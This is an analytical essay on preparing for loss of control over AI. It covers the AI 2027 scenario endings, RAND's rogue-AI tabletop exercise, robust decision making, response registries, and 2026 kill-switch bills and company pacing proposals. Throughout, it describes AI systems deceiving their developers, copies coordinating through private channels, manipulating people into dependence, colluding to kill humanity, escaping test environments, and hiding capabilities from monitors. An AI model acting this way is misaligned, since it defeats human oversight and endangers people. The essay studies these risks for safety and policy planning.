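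The committee hears that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind. It could freeze Agent-4 and go back to an older model, or accept the chief executive's compromise of continuing at almost full speed with extra training and monitoring. Sabotaging the Chinese project or negotiating a last-minute treaty seems extreme. People can still switch Agent-4 off, but they don't know whether they need to.

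In the ending where humanity goes extinct, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the ending where humanity survives, two members change their minds and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

| When | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Quick fixes make the warning signs go away | The committee cuts the private channel between Agent-4's copies, then finds enough evidence to shut it down |
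| November 2027 | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designed, gains more autonomy; the president turns down China's offer of a pause | OpenBrain switches to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read |
| December 2027 | Probably the last month in which people could keep control | China has caught up, and talks about a slowdown fail |
| 2028 | AI systems spread through both countries' armed forces | OpenBrain builds a superintelligence that its researchers can't properly check |
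| 2029–2030 | The American and Chinese systems make a secret deal and later kill humanity | People survive, with a small committee in charge of the AI systems |

In October, the committee in AI 2027's slowdown ending cuts Agent-4's private channel before deciding whether Agent-4 is dangerous. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies contradict each other, which convinces the committee that Agent-4 is dangerous. Because the committee starts with a less drastic step, it can wait for this evidence before deciding what else to do.

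In the race ending, people lose control about two and a half years before they die, as in Kokotajlo's 2020 argument about the point of no return. The December date marks a soft point of no return, in Alfour's terms. According to *AI 2027*, people could probably still "pull the plug" that month, but few of those with access to Agent-5 would want to, because they talk to it for hours a day and rely on its advice. It becomes clear to everyone only by late 2029 that the machines would win a fight.

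Even in the slowdown ending, a committee of only 10 to 20 people controls the AI systems. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

### The "terrifying path" and other objections

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025, Kokotajlo called the slowdown ending an "incredibly terrifying path". The team had started from a tolerable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might produce it. In the resulting plan, OpenBrain uses up its lead on a few months of safety work, gets lucky and then goes back to racing. Kokotajlo said many people at AI companies are in effect aiming for this. He would prefer international coordination, and the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, reports that he gives humanity a 25–30% chance of reaching that better future.

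Other critics doubt the whole story. In tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian article, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismisses it as fiction and calls some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, thinks AI systems would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world, and that social inertia slows drastic change.

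Kokotajlo has an answer to the point about inertia, at least for factories. He started from how fast countries converted their industry in the Second World War, which already includes ordinary delays, and guessed that superintelligent managers could go five times faster. That guess affects when the robots take over, but people have already lost control by then. Murray's objection is stronger against an earlier step, in which the US government comes to rely on Agent-5 within weeks of first using it, because governments rarely adopt anything that fast.

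One reader objected that a system as capable as Agent-4 would never let a committee cut its private channel. An author replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research and much worse at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario written with the team's help, assumes instead that Agent-4 resists and that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind.

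### Dates that moved out and back

The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely single year but never thought it was more likely than not, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. Around the start of 2026 the team published a new model. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the model put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in such coverage, though Kokotajlo agreed that events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

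The forecast dates then moved closer again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved the group's dates slightly closer in August, and the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, described earlier, moved them closer still.

For planning, the speed of events matters more than the year they happen. AI 2027 says AI could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in its story. The two months between the October vote and the end of December would become about 12 days or ten months. In ten months, a committee could make a mistake, notice it and vote again.

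### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which officials and analysts made the decisions themselves, whereas *AI 2027* scripts how everybody votes. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups were very different, with 9 junior analysts among the 12 players in the third run and only officials among the 11 in the fourth.

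The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president in a national security crisis. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun taking over factories.

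Before the players knew the cause of the attack, they faced responses that undermined each other. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help almost immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help.

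The players therefore looked for "no-regret" steps, which make sense whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. An example with invented numbers shows when such steps are best. Suppose the right targeted response has a value of 10, a wrong one has a value of −10, and the no-regret steps have a value of 4. If the most likely suspect is responsible with probability p, the targeted response has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, which is more than 4 only when p is above 70%. Role-play is a good way to notice that the responses conflict, and the calculation is easy after that.

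The players also found a lot missing:

- a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down selectively
- a list of the infrastructure most at risk
- a quick way to study an unfamiliar AI model and trace its owner
- communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised
- backup systems for finance, food and health care
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI

Some of these overlap with what Somani and colleagues recommended in RAND's separate report on emergency preparedness. Others raised new disagreements. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

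Players naturally wanted to know who was behind the attack, since RAND had designed the exercise to withhold that information. The July 2026 incident suggests that the design was realistic, because OpenAI took a week to recognise that the intruders Hugging Face had shut out were OpenAI's own agents, even though the answer was in its files all along. Government analysts might have found it sooner, but OpenAI might have too if a rule had required AI companies to check their own systems after any such attack.

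Four runs are too few for precise conclusions. A need that only half of all possible groups would raise still has a 1 in 16 chance of coming up in all four. RAND also wrote the AI agents' behaviour in advance, so the exercise provides evidence about people but not about AI. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat it with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid identification of the attacker, which could show whether a capability changes what people decide or only makes them feel better prepared.

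### Working back from the crisis

Backcasting means planning backward from an imagined crisis. A planner picks a moment in the crisis when people lacked something they needed, asks what they would have needed in place a month earlier, and repeats the question for earlier dates until the answer is something people can begin now.

At the October vote in *AI 2027*, the committee needs better evidence within days. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers find it, but OpenBrain first has to vet several dozen of them because it has only about ten suitable specialists of its own. A company could vet such people a year ahead. It could also agree in advance to cut the channel between a model's copies, without a vote, if a certain combination of warning signs appeared. Before training began, engineers would have to build the model so that somebody could cut that channel.

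In two of RAND's runs, backcasting led players to consider physical shutdown switches in robots and other networked machines. The players immediately saw problems with security and civil rights, and doubted that the many manufacturers could work together. Finding such problems early is useful because a government that first thought of the switches during an attack would have no time to solve them.

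The method's weakness is that the imagined crisis determines the answers. Players whose scenario had robots attacking Los Angeles asked for ways to stop robots. A group given a hospital whose doctors can no longer work without AI would have asked for training budgets. RAND intends to compare results across its scenarios and look for preparations that recur. Numerical tests can apply the same idea to thousands of futures.

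### Vivid stories, missing branches and final endings

A detailed story is easier to believe than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true. More than a million people read *AI 2027* in its first few weeks, and some of them probably came away thinking that its ending was likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more often true, but he thinks that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is improbable. An outcome can also be much more likely than any one story that leads to it. If 30 different stories each have a 1% chance of happening, and all of them end in lost control, the chance of losing control is 30%.

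Specific claims are also useful because they can be proved wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. That is a respectable result for a forecast of this kind, but it covers only 2025, and they consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The grades provide almost no evidence about whether an Agent-4 would deceive its makers or how a committee would vote.

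The shortage of branches is harder to excuse. A story with ten yes-or-no turning points has 1,024 possible versions, but in a video about *AI 2027*, one of its creators admits that they wrote only "one and a half". They offered prizes for alternatives and said they would publish more scenarios. One result, a later scenario with three American companies, keeps the fast progress of the original, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason. The team's 25 tabletop exercises don't make up for the missing branches either. Even if 15 of them had ended in lost control, chance alone would leave the underlying rate uncertain, between about 40% and 80%, and the result would still depend on how the organisers set up the games. Outsiders learn even less from rehearsals that companies such as OpenAI hold in private.

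AI 2027's race ending treats lost control as final from December 2027, although people keep the physical means to act for perhaps two more years. If they had even a 10% chance of regaining control in each of those years, their chance of regaining it at some point would be 19%. Agent-5 spends those years making sure nobody wants to try, which is a reason to expect a low recovery rate, but a leaked document or a fatal accident could still change people's minds, as the leaked memo does in October. The slowdown ending includes one recovery, after which control is never lost again. Neither ending looks much like the repeated losses and recoveries at OpenAI in 2026.

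The team's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, partly answers this. Rodriguez and Cox say it aims for a cautious decade of AI development that keeps "the whole thing reversible". Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that companies in the scenario would disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outside groups could check their work. Lawfare uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for this approach of testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. Testing policies is a better use of scenarios than prediction, because a policy that fails even in a story its supporters wrote is unlikely to work in practice.

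RAND's exercise could test recovery more directly by adding a third turn. The players would learn that the attacks had stopped a month ago, that nobody was sure every copy of the agents was gone, and that hospitals and banks wanted their networks back by Monday.

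## Testing plans across many futures: robust decision making and response registries

A computer model can run a plan through thousands of futures and record where it fails, while a written scenario or a role-played crisis covers only a few. This helps most under deep uncertainty, when people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the right model. For example, the earlier choice between plans X and Y depended on whether the chance of strong influence was above 23%, which nobody can know.

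### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making grew partly out of an argument about war simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat models to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics questioned how useful that insight was.

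*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, which uses models to test plans across many possible futures rather than to describe a single best-estimate future. Planners first list the available plans, the goals and the uncertainties they can't control. They run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of those uncertainties, and software searches the results for the conditions that separate failures from successes. Planners then revise the plans to cope with those conditions and run the test again.

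Robust decision making looks for a plan that does acceptably well across many different futures, even if it is best in none. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. One reason is that opponents can attack a sensible policy by casting doubt on the forecast behind it. Under robust decision making, they can add their own futures to the set being tested.

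### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California had a long-term plan that would work well if the climate didn't change. It relied on 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes a test of the plan in 200 simulated futures with declining rainfall. The researchers counted the plan as a failure in any future where supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the expected cost.

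The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. It was likely to fail when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported supplies, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin. The researchers then tried a version that could change over time. The agency would track its spare supply, averaged over five years, and invest in water efficiency and storm-water capture only if that figure fell below a set level. This cut the number of failures to about 30. Making every improvement immediately prevented almost all the failures, but might have used up a lot of the agency's staff time and political goodwill.

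The researchers left out wetter futures and did not weight the 200 they tested by likelihood, so these results don't mean the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. The results also come from a simulation rather than 35 years of experience. The agency's problem was easier than most AI planning because local water was cheaper than imports, so acting early saved money. The agency could also assume it would still be running the water system when supplies fell.

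### Plans X, Y and Z under every set of odds

The same test works on the earlier example of plans X, Y and Z. X adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if people have strong influence over AI development, and nothing otherwise. Y adds 4 points with strong influence and 3 with weak influence. Z adds 1 point with weak influence and 4 with none. The original calculation used probabilities of 0.2 for strong influence, 0.5 for weak and 0.3 for none. Suppose instead that a planner tries every possible combination of probabilities and calls a plan acceptable if its expected gain is at least 2 points.

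X fails this test whenever the chance of strong influence is below 20%. Y fails when having no influence is too likely, which is exactly when Z passes. This suggests combining Y and Z in a hypothetical plan W, with a smaller version of Y's safety measure and some of Z's training and backup systems. W gains 3 points under strong influence and 2 under either weak or no influence.

| Plan | Acceptable in | Best of the four in |
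|---|---|---|
| X | 64% of combinations | 55% |
| Y | 67% | 19% |
| Z | 33% | 23% |
| W | 100% | 3% |

W is almost never the best plan, but it is always acceptable under this standard. Under a stricter standard of 2.5 points, W would pass in only 25% of combinations and X in 56%. These percentages also count every combination equally, which assumes that all combinations are equally likely.

### Expected value, regret and guaranteed minimum

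A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it gains than the best available plan would have gained. X's largest regret is 4 points, in the future where people have no influence and Z gains 4. Y's largest regret is 6 and Z's is 10, both in the strong-influence future, where X gains 10.

| Plan | Expected gain | Largest regret | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | **4** | 0 |
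| Y | **2.3** | 6 | 0 |
| Z | 1.7 | 10 | 0 |
| W | 2.2 | 7 | **2** |

Choosing by expected value favours Y. This rule assumes that the probabilities are good enough to act on, and that a large gain in one future makes up for gaining nothing in another. Y's lead is small, and W overtakes it if the chance of having no influence is above one in three instead of 30%.

Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest favours X, which achieves nothing in two of the three futures. The rule needs no probabilities, but it treats a missed opportunity as seriously as an equally large loss, so X's 10 points dominate the comparison. If X gained only 6, W would have the smallest largest regret. The result also depends on which plans are on the list. If a fifth plan gained 8 points with no influence and nothing otherwise, its own largest regret would be 10, so it would not be chosen. But adding it would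 raise X's largest regret from 4 to 8, and W would then be chosen instead of X.

W also has the best guaranteed minimum, because it is the only plan that gains at least 2 points in every future. Choosing by this minimum assumes that only the worst case matters, however unlikely. By this rule, a planner who was 99% sure of strong influence would still choose W, with an expected gain of 3 points, over X, with 9.9. This is too cautious for most decisions, but it makes more sense when the worst case is a permanent loss of control, which leaves no later chance to make up for a bad choice. Even then, W guarantees only a slightly better chance of a good outcome.

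### Plans that change course

All four plans are fixed in advance, but the California agency did much better once its plan could respond to events. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for designing plans that can do this. Planners estimate a "sell-by date" for each action, after which it no longer meets the plan's goals, and draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with stations where they can change lines. They also watch quantities called signposts, and each trigger is a set value of a signpost.

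Their example is the supply of fresh water from the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. They estimated that existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years and that modest improvements would add another 10. Raising the lake's water level substantially would not be necessary before about 2080, so the government could wait, as long as its planning rules kept the option open.

London's flood defences show how such plans work in practice. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review of the plan brought forward the deadline for adapting defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050. It also moved the decision on the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, 30 years before the chosen option has to be in place in 2070. The agency attributes the earlier dates to accelerating sea level rise.

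Haasnoot and colleagues point out that most actions need this kind of lead time, and that some signals are hard to detect. Extreme river flows, for example, vary so much from year to year that a real change could take decades to confirm.

Lead time matters far more when the danger grows quickly. If a measure of danger doubles every d months, and people need L months to confirm a warning and act on it, the trigger has to be no higher than this share of the dangerous level:

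trigger = 2^(−L/d)

Suppose confirmation takes 2 months and action takes 12, so L is 14 months. If the danger doubles every ten years, the trigger can be as high as 92% of the dangerous level. If it doubles every four months, the trigger has to be about 9%, and at that level many people will think the danger is remote and the alarm is false.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, make a similar argument without the formula. They warn that conclusive evidence about an AI system may arrive only when intervention has become harder or less effective. They would let regulators act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards after interim test results, because the harm from delay often compounds while the burdens of early action grow additively. This reasoning holds for harms that spread from system to system, but it is a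 weak reason to restrict an AI tool whose failures stay contained.

### Do company safety policies assume control?

AI companies already use capability thresholds as triggers in their safety policies. If a model passes one, the company commits to halting or withholding its release unless stronger safeguards are in place. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that these policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed. They set out what each company will do about its own models, but not how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if a model got out of control.

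One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to make itself more capable. It is unclear how dangerous this is, and the policies contain no explicit trigger or procedure for it. Anthropic noted that a developer could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. This is a rare rule that responds to other companies, but it loosens precautions without limiting the damage.

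Mengesha's argument is stronger about coordination than about failure in general. He relies on policies from 2023 to 2025, and OpenAI's August 2026 rule for severe alerts does prepare for failures inside the company. But in September OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, which is the kind of assumption Mengesha criticises. He considers prevention the best investment against existential risk, but argues that further effort may now do more good if it goes into preparing for failure.

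Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate policy, in which players contribute to a shared fund to avoid a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who understand the stakes. He concludes that AI developers need to see one another's intended responses. The experiments support this only partly, because developers can know a rival's plans without knowing where the danger begins.

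### How a Scenario Response Registry would work

Mengesha proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. For each one, AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and overlaps in these plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

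Plans that look sensible separately can fail together. Suppose a hospital group plans to switch to company B's model if company A withdraws its own, and company B plans to pause all its models if a competitor has a serious incident. Neither could spot the problem from its own plan, but anyone who read both filings would see that the hospitals might lose both models on the same day if company A had a serious incident. As in robust decision making, people can find this problem without agreeing on how likely the scenario is.

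Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts, and its robustness scores would affect how closely auditors examined it. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger fired. Suppose a pause costs a company $200 million and its bond is worth $500 million. If the company considered only money, it would pause only if it thought the chance of losing the bond if it carried on was above 40%. A bond also gives companies a reason to choose triggers so extreme that they never fire, so reviewers would have to assess the triggers too.

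False alarms are a serious problem for such a scheme. Mengesha accepts that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. Bonds could make the problem of false alarms worse, because a company might shut down a harmless system to protect its money. A grace period like the one in OpenAI's 30-minute rule would reduce that risk.

Cost is another obstacle, because a company that keeps emergency staff on standby or delays a product bears the expense while the benefits are spread across society. Mengesha's minimum version is affordable, since it needs only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. But the companies that volunteer may be the ones that already prepare well. Some could also file impressive plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, though drills might expose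 this.

Companies and governments also have reasons for secrecy. Vague commitments preserve a company's bargaining power, and governments don't want rivals to learn their weaknesses. Mengesha would restrict access to the filings and start with registries within single countries or between partners such as the United States and Britain. Restricted files can still leak, as OpenAI found in July 2026, and a list of what would prompt a shutdown would help an attacker or an AI system that resists correction.

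Kolt and colleagues argue that very detailed rules can't anticipate everything a complex system might do, and that broader standards leave regulators room to respond. This is a reason to keep the filings short. A registry is therefore likely to be most useful in the first hours of an incident, when people need to know whom to call and who is allowed to stop what.

If Hugging Face had alerted a response registry on 13 July, when it shut OpenAI's agents out, and every developer running security tests had committed to checking its own agents that day, OpenAI might have stopped them six days earlier. The registry would not have prevented the intrusion itself.

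### Whether anyone can still act

An adaptive plan is useful only if somebody can act when the trigger fires. A planner choosing between X, Y and Z might prefer to wait until it is clear how much influence people will have, then pick the plan that suits that future. If this always worked and the delay did no harm, the expected gain would be 4.7 points, twice that of Y. But Z consists of training and backup systems that people have to build before they lose control. Anyone who waits until people have no influence is too late to start Z, which lowers the expected gain to 3.5. Delay would probably weaken X and Y as well. Waiting is better than starting Y today only if X and Y keep more than 66% of their value.

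A better approach is to spend a quarter of the budget on Z now and hold back the rest. If a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the full budget, as in the earlier example, and three-quarters achieves 87% as much, the expected gain is 3.9 points. The planner could then lose up to half the value of the remaining money through delay and still do slightly better than with Y. Preparations for regaining control should therefore start before any trigger is reached.

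Planners can also use the ability to act as one of their signposts. The California agency tracked its water reserve, and an AI company could track how long its staff take to stop a system in a drill. If the time exceeds a set limit, the company can fix the problem while it still has control. It also helps to assign the same trigger to several organisations, because one may be able to act when another can't. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face acted before OpenAI did.

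Another option is to make stopping the default. If a system's permission to run expires every month unless a named official renews it, the system stops when nobody can make a decision. The mechanism can fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September. It also does little against gradual dependence, because people who can't manage without a system will keep renewing its permission.

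## Shutdown laws and capability limits: the value of keeping the ability to stop

A working off switch costs money to maintain, and its owner may never use it. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave economists a way to value this kind of ability by studying decisions that nobody can undo, such as clearing a wild area for development. If people will learn more later, comparing the average results of each choice overrates the irreversible one, because the averages leave out the chance to act on what people learn. The omitted amount is the option value of keeping the choice open, and it exists even for people who don't mind taking risks.

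### When waiting is worth its price

Suppose a government is deciding whether to run its tax office on a new AI system. The system is safe with probability 0.8, and committing to it now yields 10 if it is safe and −30 if it isn't, an average of 2. The government could instead wait and run a trial, which costs 3, reveals whether the system is safe and lets the government stop it if necessary. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. The ability to stop avoids an average loss of 6, twice the cost of the trial. (The numbers are invented.)

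This assumes that stopping always works. If it works only with probability q, and an unsafe system otherwise runs on, then

value of waiting = 5 − 6(1 − q)

Waiting beats committing only when q is above one half. When q is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.2, because the government gives up some value to discover a danger that it usually can't do anything about.

The trial also has to reveal the danger. If it detects an unsafe system 70% of the time, and stopping then works 70% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 49%, which is just too low to justify the trial.

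Control can also weaken during the trial. If q starts at 0.9 and falls by 15% a year as the tax office loses staff who know the old system, it will be 0.77 after one year and 0.47 after four. A trial long enough to be very thorough could therefore be worse than none.

A reliable switch can justify trying a riskier system that the government should otherwise refuse. If the probability of safety is 0.7, committing to the system yields −2 on average and refusing it yields 0. A trial yields 4 − 9(1 − q) on average, where q is the reliability of the switch, so it is better than refusing if q is above 56%. But officials who believe q is 0.9 when it is really 0.4 will expect a gain of 3.1 and get an average loss of 1.4. Without a switch, they would have refused the system and avoided that loss.

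### What the Kill Switch Act would allow

Several proposals from 2026 would create or protect an ability to stop AI systems. The most detailed is U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the means to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these powers after determining that one of the following had happened:

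- an AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a system killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last trigger is very broad. Read literally, it might cover a chatbot that keeps offering customers unauthorised refunds, though the government's response would have to be proportionate. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers.

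All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The bill therefore might not have covered OpenAI's July incident, which began in a test. Lawyers could argue that the incident wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But it could still count as "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't limit to controlled environments. The bill might have covered the September incident, which happened in a training run. The exclusion is a serious gap because companies often switch off safeguards for tests.

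The government could also learn of an incident late, because the bill would give a company 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. OpenAI learned on July 20 of its role in that month's attack, so under the bill it could have reported as late as six days after the last shutdown. OpenAI went public much sooner, but a company with more to hide could take the full 15 days.

Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. If the system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, even the maximum penalty is less than its average daily revenue, but the government could also go to court.

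5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page, tells supporters that the bill would also make companies submit their systems for testing before deployment. The text Lieu published does not include this requirement. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as in committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

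### Other bills and a petition

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch for advanced models sold in the United States, but would leave companies to decide when to use it. Such a switch would have changed little in July, because OpenAI didn't know it needed to stop its agents.

*US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, a step that required every senator's consent. Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service.

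Paul's proposal is also a case for waiting until people know more. But Congress can repeal a requirement to build a switch, while adding switches to systems that businesses already depend on would probably be harder. The value of keeping options open therefore favours Kennedy's side, provided the law is narrow enough to exclude the prescription software that worried Paul.

The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would allow intervention earlier. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. The homeland security secretary would have to wait until an incident had occurred. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. They propose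 to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety limits, and to permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for something more modest, a mechanism to slow AI development. (5 Calls puts the number above 1,300.) The petition doesn't give anyone the power to stop AI development, but a mechanism would be valuable even to people who don't want a slowdown yet, because they might want one later and the mechanism may take years to build.

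| Proposal | Who could stop what | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order large companies to restrict or shut down their systems | An incident outside testing | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies could shut down their own models | The company's judgement | Senate fast-track failed, 16 September; House bill introduced, 24 September |
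| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, July |
| Staff petition | Nobody yet | None | Published in late July |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Each company would hold back its own more capable models | Reaching an agreed limit without adequate safeguards | Proposed on 30 November |
| Anthropic's alternatives | Each company would delay using new models to build their successors, with outside auditors watching | Several measures of capability and risk | Proposed on 4 December |

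### Agreeing to stop before the next model

The two company proposals concern models that nobody has built yet. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the first, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. Altman and Brockman point out that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, which common standards would avoid.

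The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. In the tax office example, this corresponds to the chance that a trial reveals the danger. An off switch is little use if the danger goes unnoticed. But OpenAI does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

Anthropic already imposes short waits on itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account by Tech Trenches, describes a second essay on pacing AI development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next base model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to protect the model's weights from theft. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. It wants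 Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait may be too short to learn much. It would have covered OpenAI's 11-day detection lag in July but not the 54 days it took to discover the Australian case. A 60-day wait would have covered both.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. This is a fair criticism of a voluntary pause. In his first essay, in September, Amodei called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to each company. They could check when training began, but they would still have to rely on the company's word about its earlier plans.

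Waiting also has a downside, and many people fear that it would give China the lead. In the original example, with a perfect switch, waiting is worthwhile as long as the loss from it is less than 6. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this loss is smaller than most people think because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It puts China about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow so closely. If American companies held back new releases, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might not shrink. Restricting computing power would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it. These estimates are untested, but they weaken the claim that the United States can't slow down without an agreement with China.

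### Can perplexity measure a limit?

Limiting AI capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI favours perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this measure in November and published the company's figures as pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, because AI companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

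Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned only to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make the model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

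*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, created by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

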